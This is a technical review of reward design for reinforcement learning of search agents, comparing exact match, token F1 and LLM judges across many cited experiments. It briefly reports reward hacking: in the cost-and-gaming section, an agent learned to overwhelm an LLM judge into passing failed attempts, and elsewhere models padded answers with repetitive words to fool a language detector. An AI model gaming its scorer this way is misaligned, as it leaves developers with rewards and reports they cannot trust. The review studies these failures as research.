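Defenders of exact match can answer the objection about empty groups by using larger groups instead of changing the reward. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, and they can also bring its estimated advantage closer to the true value. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO severely underestimates the advantage of a correct answer on extremely hard questions. For a question the policy gets right 2% of the time, the true average and standard deviation would give a correct answer an advantage of 7.0. A group of five can give it at most 2.0, while a lone success in a group of 64 gets 7.9.

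Larger groups did not help in Search-R1, however. Jin and colleagues trained with groups of one, three and five, and the final averages were 41.0%, 36.3% and 35.0% respectively. The larger groups learned faster but were more likely to collapse during training. A group of one has no average to subtract, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, an older algorithm. The largest group tested was five, so the result provides little evidence about groups of 64.

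Another option is to choose questions the policy can sometimes answer. Wan and colleagues first used a language model to remove questions with faulty wording or reference answers, which cut 62% of the easier pool and 39% of the harder one. They then kept only questions with success rates between 2.5% and 50%. Training on this set raised the agent's scores further, and the agent opened web pages more often instead of relying on search snippets. The experiment combined cleaning with selection, so the gain from selection alone is unknown. Because the reward came from an LLM judge, the result supports all-or-nothing scoring in general more than exact match in particular.

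Selection takes a lot of compute, and it still leaves many groups without a correct answer. If Wan and colleagues ran their 256 attempts on each of the roughly 12,000 questions left after cleaning, they generated about 3 million rollouts before training began. Even after selection, a question the policy solves 10% of the time yields no success in 43% of eight-rollout groups, and one it solves 2.5% of the time yields none in 82%. Selection also discards the questions the policy never solves. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show in a simplified model of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards that training can't create a correct answer the policy never samples. Supporters of partial credit hope that rewarding nearby answers will help the policy learn to solve such questions.

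### How much scoring error training tolerates

Exact match gives 0 to some right answers. These errors are false negatives, and wrong answers that earn the reward are false positives. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most of the errors made by answer-matching rules are false negatives. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers these rules accept are right, but the rules reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers.

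Rad and colleagues argue that errors of this size mostly slow training down. Their model depends on one quantity:

$$J=P(\text{reward}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{reward}\mid\text{wrong})$$

If $J$ is positive, the policy improves and eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect scoring. If $J$ is negative, the policy gets worse. Chen and colleagues graded the HotpotQA agent both ways, and exact match accepted about 68% as many answers as the judge did. If the judge was correct and exact match accepted no wrong answers, $J$ was about 0.68, well above zero.

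Training runs are finite, so slower learning can still mean a worse agent. Gupta and Joshi report figures from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. At $J = 0.3$, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% under clean scoring. Both kinds of error therefore lowered the solve rate, but false negatives did less harm at the same $J$.

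The pattern of errors within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. When they reversed results for a whole group at once, average performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the interval at the 20% rate ran from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. Reversing a group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so with an error rate of $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ if $p$ is below one half.

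Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, though the comparison included just two noisy runs. Exact match's errors are more like these, because it can accept one wording of an answer and reject another in the same group. But the experiments also included false positives, so they probably overstate the harm from exact match, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers.

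Exact match's errors also aren't random, since they depend on how the policy words its answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied such systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). When the scorer rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation, the models learned to avoid the notation and ended with accuracy similar to that of models trained without scoring errors. In an extreme version, the scorer rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese and another added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector, but both still learned to do the sums.

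False positives did lasting harm in the same experiments. When the scorer gave full marks to any answer within a set relative error of the true sum, the models soon earned the reward on nearly every attempt, and training stalled at a lower accuracy. Results were even worse when the scorer accepted errors on only one side of the true sum, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Partial credit is a milder case because an exact answer still earns more than a near miss.

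A policy can adapt to false negatives only if they follow a pattern it can learn. It can learn to give a short answer instead of a full sentence. But if some references include "of Prussia" and others leave it out for no clear reason, the policy has no pattern to learn. Naturally occurring false negatives do seem to lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that training with TinyV, a system that uses a small model to recheck rejected mathematics answers, reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for training with the rule alone.

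False negatives are at least easier to find. A developer can reread a sample of rejected answers, as TinyV does automatically. If the references are correct, an exact-match average is a lower bound on accuracy, whereas an average token F1 of 0.80 might come from a policy that names the wrong Prussian king every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result for right-or-wrong rewards: without outside checks on correctness, no analysis of the training record can reliably identify which rewarded answers are wrong.

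### Wrong answers that earn rewards on many questions

Near misses on different questions can reinforce one another because the same model answers all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this effect by training a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The network was small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each question, the scorer accepted the right product and one specific wrong number. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong number, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

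Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong, averaged over the questions. When each question had its own wrong number, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong number, the wrong share averaged 16.0% after training, and accuracy reached only 84.0%. In that case the wrong share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and its median was slightly below the starting level. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO and groups of eight, where the wrong share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate wrong numbers and rose by 66 points with a shared one.

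This happens because training lowers a wrong number's probability on questions where the scorer rejects it and raises it on questions where the scorer accepts it. These changes combine, since all the questions update the same parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen tested this by giving each question its own copy of the network, and the effect of sharing a wrong number disappeared. They also compared two repairs to the scorer that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the shared wrong number led to higher true accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

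These experiments used rewards of 0 and 1 and a tiny network with planted errors, so extending their results to partial credit in search agents is an inference. But token F1 does reward the same wrong answer on different questions. "New York" scores 0.50 when the reference is "New Jersey", "New Orleans" or "New Zealand", so a policy that gives it whenever it can't identify a place will often earn partial credit. Exact match scores "New York" 0 in all these cases, and the update discourages it whenever another rollout in the group is right.

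The danger should also change during training. In Li, Pandey and Chen's analysis, a shared wrong answer gains probability roughly when the fraction of its probability that falls on questions that accept it is higher than the policy's overall success rate. As that rate rises, an answer that training first reinforced can start to lose probability. Token F1 should behave similarly, because a score of 0.50 is above the group's average when most rollouts score 0 and below it once most are right. Training would therefore reinforce a habit like answering "New York" most on the hardest questions, where exact match also gives the least signal.

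## The case for judging meaning instead of shared words

Exact match and token F1 compare strings, while an LLM judge compares meanings. On the Prussian question, a reliable judge would accept "Frederick William I" with or without "of Prussia", and would reject Frederick William II and George II. In the earlier group of four rollouts, the two right answers would each get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1, which neither exact match nor token F1 achieves.

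Many developers prefer to test agents with a judge, even when they train them on something else. *SearchGym* (2026) trains search agents on token F1 but tests them with a 72-billion-parameter judge, so that a right answer still counts when it is worded differently. This means the definition of a right answer changes between training and testing. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes rule-based scores and LLM judges as the two common kinds of training reward for research agents.

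### Replacing token F1 with a cheap judge

Wan and colleagues tested using a language model to judge answers during training as well as in the final test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to search Google and read web pages, with at most ten turns per question. They compared two versions that differed only in the reward, which came from token F1 in the first and from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, in the second. They trained each version three times and tested it on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, where the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash marked every answer right or wrong.

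The agents trained with the judge did substantially better. Wan and colleagues show this in a pair of learning curves and don't give the size of the gap. Their best agent scored 71.1% and the F1-trained agent scored 61.4%, but the best agent also had a different training algorithm, better training questions and a rule that let it recover from malformed tool calls during testing. The recovery rule added 1.2 points. If the new algorithm and questions also helped, as the curves suggest, the judge contributed less than 8.5 points of the 9.7-point difference.

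On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the source of the Prussian question, the F1-trained agent scored 92.0% even though F1 can give the wrong king a higher score than the right one. The best agent scored 90.8%. The largest difference was on GAIA, where the score rose from 26.2% to 49.2% with all the changes combined.

A judge that marks answers right or wrong produces fewer empty groups than exact match, but it doesn't eliminate them. Wan and colleagues found that a considerable share of their questions had rollouts that were all correct or all incorrect, so they filtered questions by difficulty. They also tried a small reward for finishing with an answer even if the judge rejected it, like the 0.1 floor in ReSearch, but it made almost no difference.

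Training with the judge worked better in this experiment, even though token F1 drew more distinctions between rollouts, because the judge's distinctions were more accurate. But two of the three training datasets consist of questions that often need only one search, so the policy had a fair chance of finding right answers to reinforce. The result might not hold on questions that the policy almost never gets right.

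### Errors that better normalisation would fix

Wan and colleagues looked for errors in token F1 by comparing its scores with Gemini Flash's verdicts on the 1,176 test answers. They published examples of each kind of error but did not count how often each kind occurred.

| Reference | Model's answer | Right? | Token F1 | Would better normalisation fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 0 | yes |
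| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | yes | 0 | yes, with a list of units |
| 2 | Second | yes | 0 | yes, with a list of number words |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 | partly, by removing word endings |
| a commercial | Through advertisements | yes | 0 | no |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | no | 0.67 | no |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 | no |
| 2ℤ | ℤ₂ | no | 1.00 | in this case, by keeping formulas whole |

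The first error is odd because the scorer was supposed to remove punctuation, turning "56,000" into "56000". The score of 0 suggests that it replaced the comma with a space instead, leaving two tokens, "56" and "000". The same fault would explain the last row, where 2ℤ is the set of even integers and ℤ₂ is the integers modulo 2, which has only two elements. Splitting the typesetting code for each at its punctuation would produce the same three pieces in a different order, and token F1 ignores order. Deleting punctuation outright would fix both rows but would also turn 3.5 into 35, so parsing numbers and formulas separately is safer.

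Some other errors came from the references. One stored answer was "akele" for a wolf called Akela, another was "eddieredmayne", and a third was the letter of a multiple-choice option where the agent had given the number itself. A developer could fix these by hand or add alternative references. A judge can often infer the intended answer if it is also given the question.

Normalisation can't help when two phrases mean the same thing but share no words, as with "a commercial" and "through advertisements". It also can't help with the wrong birth year, because two of the three words match. A threshold can't reject that wrong year and still accept "López Obrador" for "Andrés Manuel López Obrador", because both answers score 0.67. Comparing letters instead of words would give the wrong illustrator's name even more credit, since "Lauren" and "Laurel" differ in only one letter. A program could parse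 dates and require the day, month and year to agree, but that is exact match applied to dates.

Exact match gives 0 to every answer in the table. It wrongly penalizes the right answers, as token F1 does, but it doesn't reward the wrong ones, whereas token F1 gives credit for the wrong date. The examples are evidence against both rules as measures of meaning.

### Long answers and a choice of scorers

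Overlap becomes less informative as answers get longer. If an answer copies an $n$-word reference but replaces one word with a word that isn't in it, then precision and recall are both $(n-1)/n$, and

$$F_1=1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Token F1 falls to 0.67 when one word of a three-word date is wrong, but only to 0.93 when one word of a 14-word sentence is wrong, even if that word reverses the meaning.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, give an example of this length. They trained agents to answer questions about scientific papers, and their sample reference describes a step forward in learning "high-performance generalist agents". They scored three answers against it:

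- A paraphrase, which they consider the best of the three, gets 0.643.
- A copy of the reference with "expert" in place of "generalist", which is wrong, gets 0.929.
- The phrase "in learning high-performance generalist agents" written three times gets 0.357.

The third figure should be about 0.345 by their formula, since five of the answer's 15 words count as matches with the 14-word reference. Under Wan and colleagues' definition, which ignores repeated words, the same answer would score 0.53. The repetitive answer still scores lower than the other two, so training would discourage it if all three were in the same group. But if every other rollout scored 0, GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as it would a lone correct answer.

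Wang and colleagues use a judge for only some questions. Their program, which they call a reward router, picks one of 17 scoring functions based on the question type. It compares true-or-false answers, whole numbers and short strings exactly, and can allow a tolerance for decimals. For lists, it can check whether each item appears in the reference list. It uses an LLM for free-text answers and for formulas, which can be equivalent without looking alike. Other functions combine these checks, for example by requiring an answer to pass several of them.

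When the chosen function returns a score on a scale, the program uses a threshold to convert it to a pass or a fail, which removes any partial credit the scorer could have provided. Suppose an answer should make three points and the threshold is one half. An answer that makes two of them gets the same reward as one that makes all three, so the policy has no incentive to add the third. An answer that makes only one gets nothing. A threshold of 1 would restore the incentive to make all three points, but near misses would again get a reward of 0.

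The full PaperGuide system with 7 billion parameters scored 25.3% on AirQA-Real and 48.3% on SciDQA, two sets of questions about papers. Versions lacking the router, a second training component or both scored 22.6% to 23.8% on AirQA-Real and 43.0% to 46.2% on SciDQA. The router seems to help, but part of the advantage on AirQA-Real may come from grading the test with the same family of scoring functions that supplied the reward. SciDQA is a better check on this because an LLM judge scored its answers from 0 to 10.

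### How accurate a cheap judge is

The same concern applies to the results of Wan and colleagues, who trained an agent on one Gemini model's verdicts and tested it on another's. The agent may have learned what Gemini models tend to accept as well as how to answer correctly. The agent trained on F1 had no similar chance to adapt to the test's judge. A third Gemini model had also removed faulty questions from the test set.

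Their main evidence for the cheap judge is that it agreed with the larger one on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, or 97.62%. They read the other 28 themselves and found that the cheap judge had wrongly accepted four and wrongly rejected 11, while the larger judge had wrongly rejected 13. On these cases the cheap judge was about as accurate as the larger one, which costs five times as much. Most of its errors were wrong rejections, which Rad and colleagues found less harmful than wrong acceptances.

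The quantity $J$ from the previous section gives a rough idea of what this means for training. If two thirds of the 1,176 answers were right, the cheap judge wrongly rejected 1.4% of the right answers and wrongly accepted 1.0% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.98, compared with 0.68 for exact match on Chen and colleagues' HotpotQA agent. But this counts only the errors on which the two judges differed, so it misses any wrong answer that both accepted.

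Two other checks partly address the problem of shared errors. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 random verdicts from the larger judge by hand and found strong agreement with their own. They also trained an agent with GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge, and saw no clear difference in the Gemini-graded test scores. The gain therefore doesn't depend on using one company's models for both training and testing. A weakness common to both companies' models could still inflate it. The most direct test would be to have people grade answers from the F1-trained and judge-trained agents without knowing which agent wrote each one.

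A better scorer doesn't always change which agent looks best. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) scored four trained question-answering agents with both token F1 and an LLM judge, and the judge's ranking did not differ systematically from F1's. This is weak evidence that F1 is good enough, because the agents' average judge scores were close together, from 3.22 to 3.39 out of 5. The comparison also covers only testing, where a scorer that undervalues every agent's answers by a similar amount can still rank the agents correctly. In training, the scorer also has to rank individual rollouts of the same question.

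### Cost and gaming

Exact match and token F1 take almost no computation, whereas a judge must read every answer. Wan and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 64 questions per step, so a run of 320 steps needs up to about 164,000 verdicts. For each verdict, though, the judge reads only a question and two short answers. The agent's web-reading tool already sends pages of up to 20,000 tokens to a similar small model, and a single rollout may involve several pages. Judging is therefore a small share of the total computation for an agent on the live web. It would be a larger share for an agent like Search-R1, which searches a local copy of Wikipedia, and larger still for the long lists that Tao and colleagues wanted to score item by item.

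A more serious objection is that a policy can learn to fool the judge. String comparison has known faults, but no wording can make it treat two different strings as equal. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated environments, reports a case in which an LLM judge supplied part of the reward during reinforcement learning. The agent learned to submit text that overwhelmed the judge, which then passed failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the submission stopped this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies whether developers can predict such failures by measuring, before training, how often a judge accepts known bad answers.

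The 97.62% describes ordinary test answers, so it is of limited use to a developer training a policy. A policy in training produces whatever earns reward, and it can find rare inputs that a random sample would miss. Wan and colleagues report no gaming of this kind, but their runs were short, and their test judge might share a weakness with the training judge. Someone training for longer would need to reread accepted answers throughout, instead of validating the judge once at the start.

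The questions they used are also the easiest kind for judging meaning. Each has a short, concrete answer and a stored reference, so the judge only has to decide whether two phrases match. They acknowledge that more abstract questions can have many acceptable answers of different quality. A judge could score those answers against a rubric, as *Deep Research* describes, but the reward would again be a matter of degree, and results on short factual questions would provide little evidence about its accuracy.

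### Whether the most accurate scorer trains best

The case for a judge assumes that a more accurate scorer makes a better reward. A small experiment from June 2026 seems to contradict this. It compared three ways of finding a model's final answer in its written solution, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 100 grade-school math problems. The lenient method looked for the right number anywhere in the text, the second took the last number, and the strict method read only what was inside the answer tags.

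Taking the last number matched an LLM judge's verdicts most closely. On 500 solutions, it had an F1 of 0.94 against the judge, compared with 0.81 for the lenient method and 0.47 for the strict one. This F1 is computed over verdicts, not words. The judge had agreed with hand labels on 48 of 50 solutions, and the labels were wrong in the other two. But after GRPO training with each method as the reward, the model trained with the last-number method solved the fewest test problems.

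| Training reward | Solved, most likely token at each step | Solved, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Lenient | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Strict | 48% | 28.2% |

The first column comes from one training run per reward and a test of 50 problems, so the drop from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven problems. If the two results were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, without counting the variation between training runs. In the second column, where the model samples its words as it does during training, the last-number reward gives a higher score than either the strict reward or no training. However, those answers were graded with the last-number method, which may favour the model trained on it.

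The experiment illustrates why a developer should test with something other than the training reward. In the strict run, the score on the training measure rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of solutions with proper answer tags also rose, from 42% to 89%, so much of the apparent progress in mathematics was better formatting. None of the runs used the LLM judge as the reward, and the experiment doesn't establish that the most faithful method is the worst reward.

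## Experiments that compare F1 with exact match in search agents

Three teams have trained otherwise similar search agents on token F1 and on exact match, and their results disagree. In March 2025, Song and colleagues found that F1 worked much better. In February 2026, Xu, Lu and colleagues found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that exact match worked better, even when they graded the agents by F1. In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues found that exact match was the worst of the three rewards they tried.

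| | March 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Qwen3.5, 0.8B |
| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Training questions | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| Seeds per reward | 1 | none reported | 3 |
| EM score after training on EM | 36.3% | 29.7% (3B), 42.2% (7B) | 27.1% |
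| EM score after training on F1 | 53.0% | 28.8% (3B), 39.1% (7B) | 30.5% |

The first column averages scores over three test datasets and the other columns over seven, so scores are comparable only within a column. A seed fixes the order of the training data and the random sampling, and repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

### The three results in detail

The R1-Searcher comparison has by far the largest gap, but nearly all of it comes from two of the three test datasets.

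| Test dataset (EM score) | Trained on EM | Trained on cover exact match | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.0% | 53.4% | 58.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.0% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| Bamboogle | 24.8% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

Strictness about wording doesn't explain the result on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. The agent trained on exact match scored 29.0% there on both exact match and cover exact match, so the more lenient measure added no right answers. Its average token F1 was 30.0%, so the answers that missed had an average F1 of only about 0.01. They were plainly wrong or missing, on a dataset that supplied nearly half of the training questions.

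The results in the middle column also weaken the case for partial credit. Cover exact match is all-or-nothing, yet the agent trained on it came within 2.5 points of the F1-trained agent on average, and it answered one more of Bamboogle's 125 questions correctly. A more lenient rule without partial credit therefore closed most of the gap between exact match and F1, although the agent learned to pad its answers with extra information.

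The rewards also differed in scale. A wrong answer earned −1 under exact match and cover exact match but 0 under F1, while all three subtracted 2 points for a format error. The format penalty was twice as large in the F1 run, relative to the difference between a right and a wrong answer. This difference in scale can't be the main cause of the exact-match agent's failure, because the cover-exact-match agent had the same scale as the exact-match agent and did well.

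Xu and colleagues followed the Search-R1 setup closely, but prompted the agent to search and answer without writing out its reasoning. They trained for 600 steps with each reward, then added a version of F1 with two small penalties.

| Model and test measure | F1 reward | EM reward | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, exact match | 39.1% | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| 7B, token F1 | 47.1% | 49.6% | 52.5% |
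| 3B, exact match | 28.8% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| 3B, token F1 | 35.0% | 35.2% | 40.0% |

Training on plain F1 gave a lower F1 score than training on exact match at both model sizes, 3B and 7B, although the difference at 3B was only 0.2 points. At 7B, the F1-trained agent did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 39.2% on exact match, compared with 36.0% for the agent trained on exact match.

Of the three comparisons, only the one by Jayadas and colleagues used multiple seeds. Their third reward was F1 with the 0.1 floor for well-formed wrong answers.

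| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Token F1 with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

These are EM scores for the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps, the longest stretch that all nine runs completed. If the reward made no difference, the exact-match reward would come last at all three seeds with probability 1/27 (3.7%), and the probability that any one of the three rewards would come last at all three is 11%. The exact-match reward also came last on token F1 and on cover exact match, which no run used as a reward.

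The size of the effect is much less certain than the ranking. Plain F1 led exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, an average of 3.3 with a standard error of 1.8. Each score is also the best of about 18 checkpoints, chosen on the same questions that produced the score, and Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap clearly larger than the error this introduces. That gap shrank with more training, so exact match may just learn more slowly. At seed 44, the only one that ran for a full pass through the data, exact match reached 31.8% by step 310, above the floored reward's 30.9% but below the 35.2% that plain F1 had reached.

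### How an agent stops answering

Xu and colleagues traced the F1 runs' low scores to the agents no longer giving answers, a failure they call answer avoidance. At both model sizes, the training score dropped sharply as the share of questions answered fell, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly steady.

Agents trained on exact match can also avoid answering. In one of their transcripts, an agent trained on exact match with a different prompt has to say when the first Curious George book came out. It finds a passage dating the book to 1941 and writes "1941" repeatedly in its reasoning, but never submits it as an answer. The stored reference is 1939, so submitting 1941 would have earned nothing.

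Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0. Spelled out, the process would go like this:

1. On a hard question, some rollouts end in a wrong answer and others end without one. All of them score 0.
2. If the baseline is above 0, all of these rollouts get the same negative advantage.
3. The update covers every token the policy wrote, so penalising a wrong answer also makes the policy less likely to open an answer at all.
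4. As answers become rarer, fewer rollouts earn a reward, and there is less to pull the policy back toward answering.

The account leaves out the right answers, which push the model towards answering. Suppose five rollouts include one right answer, two wrong answers and two with no answer. Under GRPO with exact match, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.0 and the other four rollouts get −0.5 each. The total advantage is +1.0 for the three rollouts that gave an answer and −1.0 for the two that didn't, so the update favours answering overall.

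The same holds in general. Let the policy submit an answer with probability $p$, controlled by an internal score $v$ through the usual logistic curve, and let its submitted answers earn $m$ on average. Silence earns 0, so the expected reward is $J=pm$, and

$$\frac{dJ}{dv}=p(1-p)\,m$$

Neither reward is ever negative, so $m$ can't be negative and the average update never favours silence. Token F1 is at least as high as exact match for any answer, so for two policies that give the same answers, $m$ is at least as large under F1 and the push toward answering is at least as strong. Equal zeros occur under both rewards. If they alone caused collapse, the exact-match runs should have been more likely to collapse than the F1 runs.

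Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyze a related failure in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Their rule gives 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They prove that training can drive a model to decline every question, including ones it can solve. This can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average, which requires an accuracy below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 50% when $\lambda=1$. The F1 runs had no penalty for wrong answers, so $\lambda$ was 0 and accuracy couldn't fall below the threshold. This mechanism therefore can't have started the collapse in those runs.

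The factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers, helps explain why an agent that has stopped answering doesn't start again. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the push back toward answering is about 25 times weaker. Che and colleagues show that the same factor weakens the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which developers might expect to prevent such a collapse.

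Something else must start the drift, possibly the limited sample of rollouts in each update or, in PPO, an inaccurate critic. If the critic predicts 0.5 on a question the policy can't answer, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.5. Rollouts that give no answer also get −0.5, and the two effects cancel over many samples, but a batch with few of these rollouts can still push the policy toward not answering. This could happen with either F1 or exact match.

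Other explanations concern the algorithm. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces collapses in GRPO to updates that make correct responses less likely. In its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models, more than half of the samples became less likely between iterations 120 and 140, and the models' output became more random before performance collapsed. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies a related problem, in which GRPO penalises useful steps when their rollout ends badly. But neither paper directly explains the collapsed F1 runs, because those runs used PPO.

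The difference could also be due to luck. In the same study, exact-match runs collapsed when they used a prompt that asks for written reasoning and when they used GRPO. If each of the four PPO runs in the reward comparison had an even chance of collapsing, both F1 runs would collapse and both exact-match runs would survive one time in 16. The result therefore suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

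A collapse during training also doesn't always lead to a low test score. GRPO was the least stable of the algorithms Xu and colleagues tried, but at 7B the exact-match agent trained with it scored 43.3%, compared with 42.2% for the stable PPO agent.

### Penalties for skipping a step

The repair subtracts 0.1 if the rollout contains no search and another 0.1 if it contains no answer:

$$r=F_1-0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{no search}]-0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

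A wrong answer after a search earns 0, giving no answer after a search earns −0.1, and a rollout with neither a search nor an answer earns −0.2. A perfect answer from memory earns 0.9. With these penalties, the models no longer stopped answering during training.

The penalty could work even if equal zeros didn't cause the collapse, because it increases the average push toward answering. For an agent that has searched, that push rises from $p(1-p)m$ to $p(1-p)(m+0.1)$. On a question the policy never gets even partly right, $m$ is 0, so the original reward gave no average push and the policy could drift. With the penalty, the average update on such a question still favors answering.

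With the penalties, F1 overtook exact match by 0.7 points at 7B and 2.4 points at 3B, though exact match stayed ahead on two of the seven datasets at 7B. The comparison applied the penalties only to F1, so part of F1's lead may come from the penalties, which could have helped exact match as well.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the two rewards work about equally well when training is stable. With REINFORCE in place of PPO, agents trained on plain exact match scored 43.7% at 7B and 32.8% at 3B, while agents trained on F1 with the penalties scored 44.2% and 33.1%. These differences of 0.5 and 0.3 points are smaller than the 1.5 and 3.1 points that exact match gained from switching to REINFORCE.

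The penalty for skipping the search guards against a different failure. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trained the searcher in a system of cooperating agents only on the outcome. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts with no recorded search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share with a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, while the exact-match score fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Penalising only missing answers might produce a similar agent, which almost always answers but never searches.

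Adding a search penalty to an F1 reward may prevent one kind of failure but encourage another. When Liu and colleagues tested PiCA, one of their comparison agents received a reward of F1 minus a penalty for every search, intended to make it efficient. Its performance collapsed after step 100. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports that a search agent trained on F1 alone collapsed and made excessive tool calls, while agents with additional reward terms did not collapse.

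### Finishing and answering well

Missing answers also explain much of the gap that Jayadas and colleagues found, but in their experiment exact match produced more missing answers. They examined 67,569 test rollouts per reward on the four datasets with multi-step questions. A rollout counts as aborted if it ran out of turns or gave no readable answer, and it always scores 0.

| Reward | Aborted | EM score on completed rollouts with two searches |
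|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8% | 38.6% |
| Token F1 | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| Token F1 with floor | 5.0% | 34.1% |

Agents trained on each reward did best when they searched twice, and in those cases the agents trained on exact match gave the most accurate answers. If all the agents had been equally accurate when they finished, the difference in abort rates alone would have made the exact-match agents score 12% lower than the plain F1 agents. Their average EM score was actually 11% lower. The two figures are this close partly by coincidence, because the scores cover seven datasets and the abort rates only four, but the comparison shows that unfinished rollouts are common enough to account for the whole gap.

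This doesn't show that exact match taught the model to answer better, because an agent that runs out of time on the hardest questions completes an easier set, which raises its accuracy on completed questions. The same selection effect may explain why the agents trained with the floor, which finished 95% of their rollouts, appear to be the least accurate.

The missing answers arose differently in the two studies. The F1 agents of Xu and colleagues usually answered at first but lost that habit during training. The 0.8B model gave no valid answer in 72% to 75% of its rollouts at the first step, mostly because they reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Training on either version of F1 cut the share of rollouts reaching the limit to about 1%, while training on exact match left it at 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% for the three seeds.

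Here the equal-zeros argument supports F1. F1 gives a finished rollout some reward for a partly right answer, whereas exact match gives it 0, the same as a rollout that never finishes. Early in training, the average reward was 0.045 with exact match and 0.072 with F1. A larger average reward means a stronger push toward answering, as in the formula above.

At seed 44, the F1-trained agent also went from 6.6 tool calls per question to 3.4 over the full run, and from 6,435 tokens to 3,694. The exact-match agent ended with 6.2 calls and 6,031 tokens, close to where it began. Shorter rollouts helped mainly by ending before the limit. They weren't more accurate in themselves, since in seven of the nine runs the checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher.

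The F1 runs weren't entirely stable, either. Jayadas and colleagues write that plain F1 did not trigger answer avoidance at this scale, but in the run with seed 43, the test score fell steeply between steps 130 and 190, then recovered and reached its best value at step 210. Reporting the best checkpoint hides such a temporary collapse, whatever its cause.

### What could explain the disagreement

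A fourth comparison suggests that model size is unlikely to explain why the results differ. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Qwen2.5 agent called MultiSearch on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The February comparison used the same model family, size and training data, and gave exact match a small lead. In MultiSearch, the F1 reward did better on all seven test datasets, with an average exact match score of 41.6% against 40.3% for the exact match reward. Across these comparisons, F1 has done better than exact match at 0.8B, and both better and worse at 3B and 7B.

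In MultiSearch, the reward includes bonuses for issuing several queries at once and for keeping the reference answer in the agent's notes, but the agent gets them only if its answer scores above 0. One word shared with the reference answer is enough under F1, while exact match requires the exact answer. Switching from F1 to exact match therefore also made the bonuses rarer, which complicates the comparison. The reported scores average three runs with no measure of the variation between them, so it is hard to tell how reliable a 1.3-point lead is.

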